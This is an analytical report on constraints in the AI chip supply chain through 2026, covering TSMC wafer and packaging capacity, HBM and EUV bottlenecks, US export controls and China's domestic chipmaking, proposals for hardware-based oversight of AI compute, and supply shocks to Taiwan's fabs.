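Most of the major accelerators moved to TSMC's 3 nm processes at about the same time in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in March that AI would use just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They considered these wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest.

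The jump from 10% to almost 60% is partly due to different definitions. Epoch counted only accelerators and compared them with all 3–5 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis also counted the processors and networking chips in AI servers, and compared them with 3 nm wafers alone. But much of the change is real, because Nvidia and Amazon still relied on the 5 nm family in 2025. Demand also rose quickly. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% in three months, and that their total computing power doubled.

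TSMC's 3 nm capacity had reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 but still fell short of demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, but a large increase requires new cleanrooms. Until those are built, AI companies can get more wafers mainly by taking ones planned for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if the memory and packaging were also available.

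The older shortages continue. In March SemiAnalysis described CoWoS capacity as tight but easing, partly because TSMC saw no point in adding packaging for wafers it couldn't make. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company still struggled to meet demand for CoWoS despite large yearly expansions (NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026)). Memory also remains scarce. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and ordinary memory has become so expensive that manufacturers have less reason to switch production to HBM.

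### The chain, link by link

The links differ in how quickly losing one would reduce the supply of chips and in how long replacing it would take. The replacement times below are rough estimates, mostly based on how long similar projects have taken.

| Link | Leading suppliers | Where they produce | Effect of losing the main supplier | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the US | Expansion stops, and existing machines run while spare parts last | A decade or more |
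| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | Mainly Taiwan, then South Korea and the US | Fewer accelerators within about four months | 3–5 years |
| Packaging | TSMC (about 90%), ASE, Amkor, Intel | Mainly Taiwan | Fewer accelerators within about two months | 1–2 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix (about 57%), Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Fewer accelerators within two or three months | 2–4 years |
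| Blank EUV masks | Hoya, AGC | Mainly Japan | New designs stop first | 2–4 years |
| EUV resists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Mainly Japan | Fabs slow down once stocks run out | 1–2 years |

ASML would take the longest to replace, since it spent 13 years getting from its first prototypes to products on sale, but losing it would do the least immediate harm. Chipmakers already have about 300 EUV machines, which could keep running until they needed parts that only ASML and its suppliers can provide.

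Losing TSMC's fabs would be far more urgent. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes a year or two, and those companies would then have to build fabs to handle the extra volume. Some customers have started to prepare. Tesla is having both Samsung and TSMC make its next AI chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung has also won some of Nvidia's data-center business.

Packaging has the most substitutes. ASE and Amkor have done CoWoS work for TSMC's customers, and some of Google's and Amazon's chips use EMIB, an Intel method that replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges. A packager can grow quickly, as TSMC has, but a new one would also need to raise its yields. ASE's main factories are in Taiwan too.

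HBM has three suppliers, but all of them are sold out, so if SK Hynix stopped production, the other two could not make up the loss for years. HBM also depends partly on TSMC, which makes the bottom die of SK Hynix's newest stacks.

The big chipmakers make their own advanced masks, but they buy the blanks, with their almost flawless reflecting layers, mainly from two Japanese companies. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, is the only supplier of machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light. Masks last a long time, so a shortage of blanks would delay new chips before it affected existing ones. But fabs constantly use up resists, the light-sensitive coatings, and can't store them for long. Several companies supply resists, but each fab tunes its process to a particular one and has to test a replacement thoroughly.

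A shortage of cheap materials like these can stop production, even though a rise in their prices adds little to the cost of a chip. Akimitsu uses gallium to explain that a price increase raises a product's cost in proportion to the material's share of that cost. If resist is 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip 1% more expensive, but the chip can't be made without it. Less visible parts of the supply chain are also concentrated. Akimitsu finds that five companies make 90% of silicon wafers and three have 74% of the market for chip-design software.

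### Where "92% in Taiwan" comes from

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The figure comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. It refers to Taiwan's share of 2019 manufacturing capacity for logic processes below 10 nm. The report attributed the other 8% to South Korea.

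Intel's share was zero only because it called its equivalent process 10 nm. In a 2024 report, the same two organizations put the 2022 shares at 69% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea. People still cite the older figure, and Akimitsu lists it among market figures for 2025 but credits sources from 2021.

Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than 69%, though neither number measures it directly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain in China and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC now makes some AI chips in Arizona, but in early 2026 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

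### Whether TSMC is holding AI back

In January 2026 Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC's cautious investment was already slowing AI. After a large increase in 2021, its capital spending stayed roughly flat, with declines in both 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies were responding to ChatGPT. Because a fab takes two to three years to build, he attributed the present shortage to those declines.

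Thompson thinks TSMC behaved rationally, because an empty fab would be a disaster for it, while not building one only means forgoing some extra profit. The cloud companies lose more when TSMC builds too few fabs, because they can't sell computing power they don't have. They have no alternative supplier, so he thinks only real competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk. He thinks customers are more likely to support a rival for this reason than out of fear of a war over Taiwan.

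Wei said customers had told him that TSMC's silicon, not electricity, was the bottleneck. Asked whether demand for AI was real, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." He had spent months questioning his customers and their customers, because a mistake with the 2026 budget of $52–56 billion would be "a big disaster." He also said this money would add almost nothing to chip supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

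TSMC has become bolder since then. It raised its 2026 capital spending budget to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than the $41 billion it spent in 2025, and kept it there in October (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September (Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), so it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach even the low end of that range, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. It is working on about 20 fabs at once, up from the usual four or five, and Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* cites bank forecasts of $85–90 billion for 2027. Wei now says he does not intend to "leave food on the table for others" (udn's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*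 (2026)).

TSMC is still investing a smaller share of its revenue than it did for smartphones. If sales grow 44% in 2026, to about $176 billion, its investment budget will be about 35% of revenue, compared with 44% in 2010. The comparison is slightly unfair because TSMC's prices and margins are much higher now.

Thompson's argument works better for 2026 than for the years before. AI used only about 7% of advanced logic in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so more fabs would have done little for AI as long as packaging and memory were short. TSMC could have expanded its CoWoS packaging earlier, but it does not make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Spending more on fabs in 2023 would also have required unusual foresight, because demand for phones and PCs had slumped and TSMC's sales were falling.

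The memory market casts doubt on his remedy, because HBM has three suppliers that compete fiercely and it still ran short before wafers did. SK Hynix and Micron expect the memory shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Memory makers have lived through several gluts and are as wary of building too much as TSMC is. A strong second foundry would probably have added some capacity and given AI companies another supplier, but wafers might well have run short anyway.

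### When EUV machines could become the limit

TSMC can't expand as fast as it wants, even when it is willing to pay. In June 2026 Wei said that chipmaking equipment was in short supply because the manufacturers couldn't get enough components (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, interview, March 2026).

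His calculation starts from a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs, that is, enough of them to draw a gigawatt of power. In the summary by Kandek (2026), these require about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Together the wafers pass through an EUV machine about 2 million times, which keeps 3.5 machines busy for a year. ASML ships about 70 machines a year and might reach a little over 100 by 2030. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another set of notes on the interview, puts the total by then at about 700 machines, enough for

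700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

if every one of them worked only for AI.

We can estimate when AI might reach that limit by extending current growth. Patel estimates that American data centers will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Epoch AI finds that each year the computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5-fold and leading chips become 40% more energy-efficient, so the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 / 1.4). The table assumes that the number of EUV machines rises evenly from 300 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2030.

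| Year | New AI capacity at current growth | Limit if AI uses all EUV machines | Limit if AI uses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 109 GW | 54 GW |
| 2027 | 36 GW | 131 GW | 66 GW |
| 2028 | 64 GW | 154 GW | 77 GW |
| 2029 | 114 GW | 177 GW | 89 GW |
| 2030 | 203 GW | 200 GW | 100 GW |

AI would run into the limit in 2029 if it had half the machines and in 2030 if it had all of them, which agrees with Patel. The estimate is rough. It leaves out AI data centers outside the United States, and counting them would make the date earlier. A shortage of money or electricity could also slow the growth of AI before it reaches the limit.

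More productive machines would delay that date. Patel's figures imply an average of about 65 exposures an hour, around the clock, while KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030* gives a maximum of 220 wafers an hour for current machines. Older models, downtime and layers that need more light presumably explain the difference. ASML hopes that a brighter light source will raise the maximum to 330 wafers an hour by 2030. If the whole fleet became 50% more productive, the limit in 2030 would be 300 gigawatts, and AI would reach it about a year later.

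ASML may also be able to build more machines than Patel assumes. It once planned a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. It seems to have sold only about 44 standard ones that year, since *ASML Accelerates EUV Production Amid AI Chip Demand* reports that its 2026 target of at least 60 is a 36% increase. Until recently, then, chipmakers' caution probably limited ASML's output more than its factory capacity did.

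If EUV machines ran short, TSMC could still make accelerators on its original 7 nm process, which does not use EUV and produced the A100. But a data center full of A100s would get only about a third as much computation from the same electricity as one full of newer B200s.

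## Export controls and China's attempt to build its own supply, 2018–2026

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. It never arrived, because American officials persuaded the Dutch government to let ASML's export license lapse. They didn't need any other government to agree because no other company sold EUV machines.

Other parts of the supply chain gave Washington similar power. Nearly all advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools came from companies in the United States or in places that rely on it for their defense. This power depended much more on the small number of suppliers than on which companies had won. Washington would have struggled to get the 25 leading-edge chipmakers of 2002 to cooperate. If Nikon had beaten ASML to EUV, however, Japan, also a US ally, would have decided on the license instead of the Netherlands.

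### What each measure cut off

| When | Measure | What it kept from China | Single point it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch export license lapses | EUV machines | ASML |
| 2020 | US rule on chips designed by Huawei | Foreign foundries, for Huawei | TSMC, through the American tools in its fabs |
| October 2022 | US controls on the whole country | The best accelerators, and tools for advanced fabs | Nvidia, TSMC and American toolmakers |
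| 2023 | Japanese and Dutch license rules | The better immersion machines and many other tools | ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron |
| December 2024 | US controls on memory and more tools | HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| January 2025 | US checks on foundry customers | Chips ordered through front companies | TSMC |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access | Accelerators rented abroad | Nvidia and TSMC |

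*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, gives an account of the EUV sale that agrees with Reuters' January 2020 report. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. ASML's 1999 promise to buy 55% of its EUV parts from American suppliers therefore did not give Washington a veto when it first wanted one.

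In 2020 the United States extended its "foreign direct product" rule to cover more of Huawei's chips. Under the rule, a chip can fall under American law if a fab made it with American tools or software, even if the chip contains nothing American. Every advanced fab uses such tools. TSMC, which had made Huawei's phone processors and its first large AI accelerator, stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. That December the United States also put SMIC on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

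These measures were aimed at single companies. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. Regulators now measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

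TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, just below the older A100's 4,992. The first version of the rule also set a threshold for how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. An update in October 2023 covered these chips too.

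The US controls on chipmaking equipment needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, because companies in those countries could otherwise have taken the sales that American toolmakers gave up. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. The United States then claimed control over exports of two older ASML models, until the Dutch updated their rules in 2024 and took over licensing them.

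Chinese fabs used the delay to stock up. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

An intermediary also got past TSMC's customer checks and ordered dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, more than 2 million of them by CSIS's estimate. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. A month earlier, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had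 extended American control over foreign-made equipment, and the same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Washington changes its mind about Nvidia

The controls on finished accelerators have been the least stable. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much larger concession because the H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20.

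The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule's conditions show how scarce TSMC's capacity had become. Sellers had to certify that orders for China would not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed 50% of the same product's shipments to the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States and incur a 25% tariff.

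*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipments, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or about 0.6% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents the world added in 2025. The full 880,000 would have been nearly 7%.

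Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. But Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. China therefore gained less from the policy change than Washington had offered.

China controls supply chokepoints of its own, above all in refined rare earths, and it used them as leverage in the 2025 trade talks. The United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless the agency extended it.

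### The measures of November and December 2026

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. Until late 2026, then, the controls did more to move Chinese AI work abroad than to stop it. The new BIS rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is

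12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or far fewer than a frontier developer needs. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. They also can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that they operate as one system.

Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips regardless of who their customers are, but American-owned companies are exempt. Nvidia paused orders in the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). In the short term, the requirement may move data centers from Malaysia to the United States, or at least into American ownership.

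The rule tightens checks on foundries and packagers too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based outside Taiwan and certain allied countries can no longer qualify as "authorized," which affects Israeli companies that don't already have separate approval. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

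In December Congress moved to add three bills to the annual defense act. The last committee chairman who had to consent did so on December 3 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but both chambers still had to pass the act.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or keep an inventory of them. Nvidia's industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

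The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, would cover all immersion machines, including the older models that China can still buy. The Senate's version would give American negotiators 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If they fail, the Commerce Department would have to impose the rules on foreign companies itself. An earlier draft would have denied licenses to service machines already in restricted Chinese fabs, but Eastland reports that the final text only requires companies to ask for permission.

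The Dutch government objects to the economic cost and to American control over Dutch exports. ASML could also face penalties from China, which issued regulations in April that let it fine foreign companies or freeze their assets for applying foreign laws it considers improper.

### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC had a 7 nm process by 2022 and was making phone processors with it for Huawei in 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips reached customers. This surprised many people in Washington, but TSMC's original 7 nm process had not used EUV either. SMIC also employed Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC manager who had helped Samsung catch up at 14 nm. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a Huawei phone contained a chip made with a more advanced SMIC process, which was denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but much less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm processes.

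Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of SMIC's method at about 40%, compared with a normal 80%. At that yield, SMIC needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and its method also requires more exposures per wafer. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

Huawei's accelerators make it possible to estimate how far this has set China back.

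| Huawei chip | Available | Logic made by | Approximate TPP | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC | 4,100 | 82% of an A100 (2020) |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | TSMC and SMIC | 12,500 | 35% of a B200 (2024) |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | SMIC | 8,000 | 22% of a B200 |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | Not announced | 32,000 | 89% of a B200 |

In 2019, when TSMC made its chips, Huawei was close to Nvidia in chip performance. If Huawei keeps to its plans, its best chip of 2028 will be slightly slower than the one Nvidia launched in 2024. Its Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the older 910C, which combines two large dies. Huawei partly makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them into each system, which uses more electricity.

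In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but SemiAnalysis later estimated that it would ship about 800,000, many with dies that TSMC had made. The higher figure is more plausible. If most of those chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 630,000 H100s, or 5% of the computing power the world added that year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 6% for Huawei. But Huawei's shipments are weak evidence of what SMIC can do without TSMC's dies.

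Memory may limit Huawei more than logic does. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban, and that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, could produce about 2 million in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so CXMT's output would be enough for

2,000,000 / 8 = 250,000 chips

The logic dies for those 250,000 chips would take about 16,000 wafers, less than two months of production at a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At a 40% yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 chips at two dies each.

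### A Chinese EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, using parts from older machines and the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A year after the report, SMIC was still making Huawei's newest accelerator with DUV machines.

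ASML took 13 years to go from a prototype to products on sale. At that pace, China would reach that stage in 2038, and ASML also had a head start because its prototypes could already print wafers. China should be faster, because it knows that the design works and can hire people who have built it. But it can't buy mirrors from Zeiss, and producing light is only the first of several hard problems. EUV forecasts have also usually been too early by a decade or more. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, but large-scale production is more likely in the mid-2030s.

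China has made faster progress with chipmaking tools other than lithography. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. At that rate they would have half the market by about 2033, though lithography would probably be one of the last tools they mastered.

For now, China has a small share of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China, but the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. At the end of that year, five American companies owned 71% of all AI compute, and many other American firms owned part of the remaining 29%. China's share was therefore probably closer to a tenth, not counting the compute its companies rented abroad.

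### Delay now or competition later

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's fall from 82% of Nvidia's performance to about 22%, which is hard to explain without the controls because Huawei had already shown it could design a competitive chip. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that the total computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. By that estimate, the gap in total output is much larger than the four-year gap between individual chips, and total output matters more for training frontier models.

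Critics reply that the controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers. A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing how they fail in a working fab, as ASML did with TSMC. Chinese fabs had little reason to put up with inferior local machines while they could buy the best foreign ones. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. He has an interest in saying so, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the effect he describes is real. Those sales also help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a local company could hire ASML's engineers and take the machines apart.

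China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018 and set up a large state fund for it in 2014. The US export controls probably brought a complete Chinese supply chain forward by several years. China's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it would now keep building one even if Washington dropped the controls.

The case for export controls also differs between chips and tools. As long as a memory shortage limits Huawei's output and it can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales to China mostly add to the country's compute. If Huawei could meet demand, those sales would in theory take business from it and slow its progress. Selling tools adds nothing to China's compute for a year or two, but it lets Chinese fabs expand for many years afterward. A government that cared mainly about the next five years would therefore be stricter about chips, while one that cared about the 2030s would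 worry more about tools.

How well the export controls work depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives before about 2032, the controls make it considerably more likely to be built in the United States or an allied country. If it arrives in the late 2030s, China may by then have its own EUV machines, partly because of the controls, and a chip supply that would continue if TSMC were lost.

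### Overseeing AI through its hardware

Some researchers want to use the same concentration to enforce safety rules or an international treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of doing this. The approach is appealing because large training runs need a lot of electricity and specialized chips, which are easier to detect, withhold and count than data or algorithms. But existing rules mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they have used. An inspector could measure a data center's electricity consumption, but couldn't tell from that alone whether it was training an AI model or running a climate simulation.

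A meter inside the chip would provide more information. Ansari describes one proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a processor. Each block would have a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works and that only a new license can renew. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them.

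No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, so if work began now, meters would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He argues that hardware oversight is practical only while chipmaking remains concentrated, so it may stop being practical at about the time the meters are ready. The dates above for Chinese EUV production give this some support.

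The second part of the estimate may be too long. Two thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If the stock kept tripling each year and every new chip had a meter, nearly 90% of the computing power would be metered after two years, though the older, unmetered chips would still work.

Washington can require meters in Nvidia's chips on its own authority, but not in chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. If China built a second complete supply chain, American rules alone would therefore no longer be enough for oversight. Oversight could still be possible through a treaty between the two governments, which could cover nearly every advanced chip because there would be only two supply chains to monitor. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese fabs as well as to TSMC's.

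## Shocks to the supply chain and the spread of production, 1999–2026

Taiwan lies in an earthquake zone and imports nearly all its fuel, which exposes its fabs to shocks. They have already been through several, but none stopped TSMC's production for more than a few weeks. The table gives earthquake magnitudes on Taiwan's own scale.

| Shock | Size | Lost production | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
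| Earthquake, September 1999 | Magnitude 7.3 | Roughly one to two weeks' output in Hsinchu | A few weeks |
| Chip shortage, 2020–2023 | Demand far above capacity, mostly for older chips | About 7.7 million cars in 2021, but few advanced chips | Two to three years |
| Drought, 2021 | Taiwan's worst in over 50 years | None reported by TSMC | Rain returned in early summer |
| Earthquake, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 | $92 million, or 0.4% of TSMC's revenue that quarter | A few days |
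| Earthquake, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 | $161 million, or 0.6% of TSMC's revenue that quarter | A few days |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | A fifth of the world's liquefied gas and a third of its helium | None visible in TSMC's results | None needed |

### Earthquakes, drought and missing car chips

The 1999 earthquake struck central Taiwan, about 100 km from the fabs in Hsinchu. The fab buildings held up, but the earthquake broke quartz tubes in the furnaces, ruined wafers in process, and cut the main power lines to the north, leaving the fabs without full power for several days. Memory prices jumped, even though many other companies around the world could make advanced chips at the time.

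Chipmakers later anchored their machines better. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours, and it reported no damage to its EUV machines. The weaker earthquake of January 2025 cost more because it struck closer to Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3 nm and 5 nm chips. In both cases the losses were mainly scrapped wafers.

The drought followed a year in which no typhoon reached Taiwan. The government shut off water to about a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland and cut the supply to large factories by up to 15%. TSMC recycled most of its water and trucked in more, and its revenue still rose that spring. The government had put fabs ahead of farms, and it would probably also give fabs priority in an electricity shortage.

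The chip shortage did far more economic damage, though most of that damage did not come from a disaster. Carmakers canceled orders in the spring of 2020, and by the time they wanted the capacity back, fabs were using it to make chips for laptops and other electronics. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Yet the industry shipped a record number of chips that year. The chips in short supply were mostly cheap ones made on old processes. Few companies had been building fabs for those processes, and new capacity took two years or more to arrive.

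### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on April 10, concluded that chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

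The argument begins with TSMC's electricity bill. The company used 25,000 GWh in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that cost

25 billion kWh × NT$3.81 ≈ NT$95 billion

or about $3 billion. Epoch AI calls this under 3% of TSMC's revenue. It was actually about 3.3%, since revenue that year was NT$2.9 trillion, but the difference hardly matters. A company with an operating margin of 50% would still have one of about 47% if its power price doubled. If the price rose tenfold, the margin would fall to 20%, and TSMC could pass some of the cost on to Nvidia, which has large margins of its own.

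However, if there were too little power to buy, Taiwan would have to ration it, and Epoch AI expected it to cut off other businesses before its fabs. Epoch AI also thought the United States might make sure Taiwan got enough gas, because American companies need the chips. Taiwan's government said a major gas-producing country had already assured it of supplies.

The other concern was helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, and by one estimate chipmakers use 24% of the total. Without the Gulf's supply, chipmakers would need about 36% of what was left (24 / 67). Epoch AI expected them to outbid other buyers, though it was less confident about helium than about electricity.

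Six days later, TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it had stocks of helium and several suppliers, and that the government had secured enough gas through at least May. TSMC expected no near-term disruption but warned that some chemicals and gases would probably cost more.

TSMC's results since then have been consistent with the forecast. Revenue rose 12% in the second quarter, and gross margin rose to 67.7%, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Revenue rose another 16% in the third quarter. Gross margin fell to 66.4%, which the chief financial officer attributed mainly to the cost of starting 2 nm production, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Between April and October, the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from above 30% to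 44%.

This is good evidence that the closure did little harm to TSMC, but weaker evidence for the reasoning about rationing, because the fabs kept their power. The reasoning also assumes that ships can reach Taiwan. If a blockade stopped them, TSMC could not get gas by outbidding other buyers.

Epoch AI expected the war to affect AI more through the Gulf's data centers and investors. Iran had attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers in the region and threatened to destroy one that OpenAI was to use in the United Arab Emirates. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, but this was a small part of total AI investment, which Epoch AI thought could soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

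### Why a destroyed fab is different

In all these cases the buildings, the engineers and nearly all the machines survived, so nobody had to replace a fab. TSMC lost some wafers and a few days of work, and customers could cover the gap from inventory.

A March 2021 fire at a Japanese fab owned by Renesas, a maker of car chips, is the closest recent example of real destruction. It burned about 600 square meters and damaged 23 machines. Even though toolmakers and customers rushed to help, the fab took about three months to return to its earlier output.

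TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Those times apply to a company that can order machines normally and send experienced engineers from its other fabs. If Taiwan's fabs were lost in a war, every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines at once, and many of the people who know how to run them might be dead or unable to leave. Past recovery times are therefore almost useless for estimating how long the industry would take to recover.

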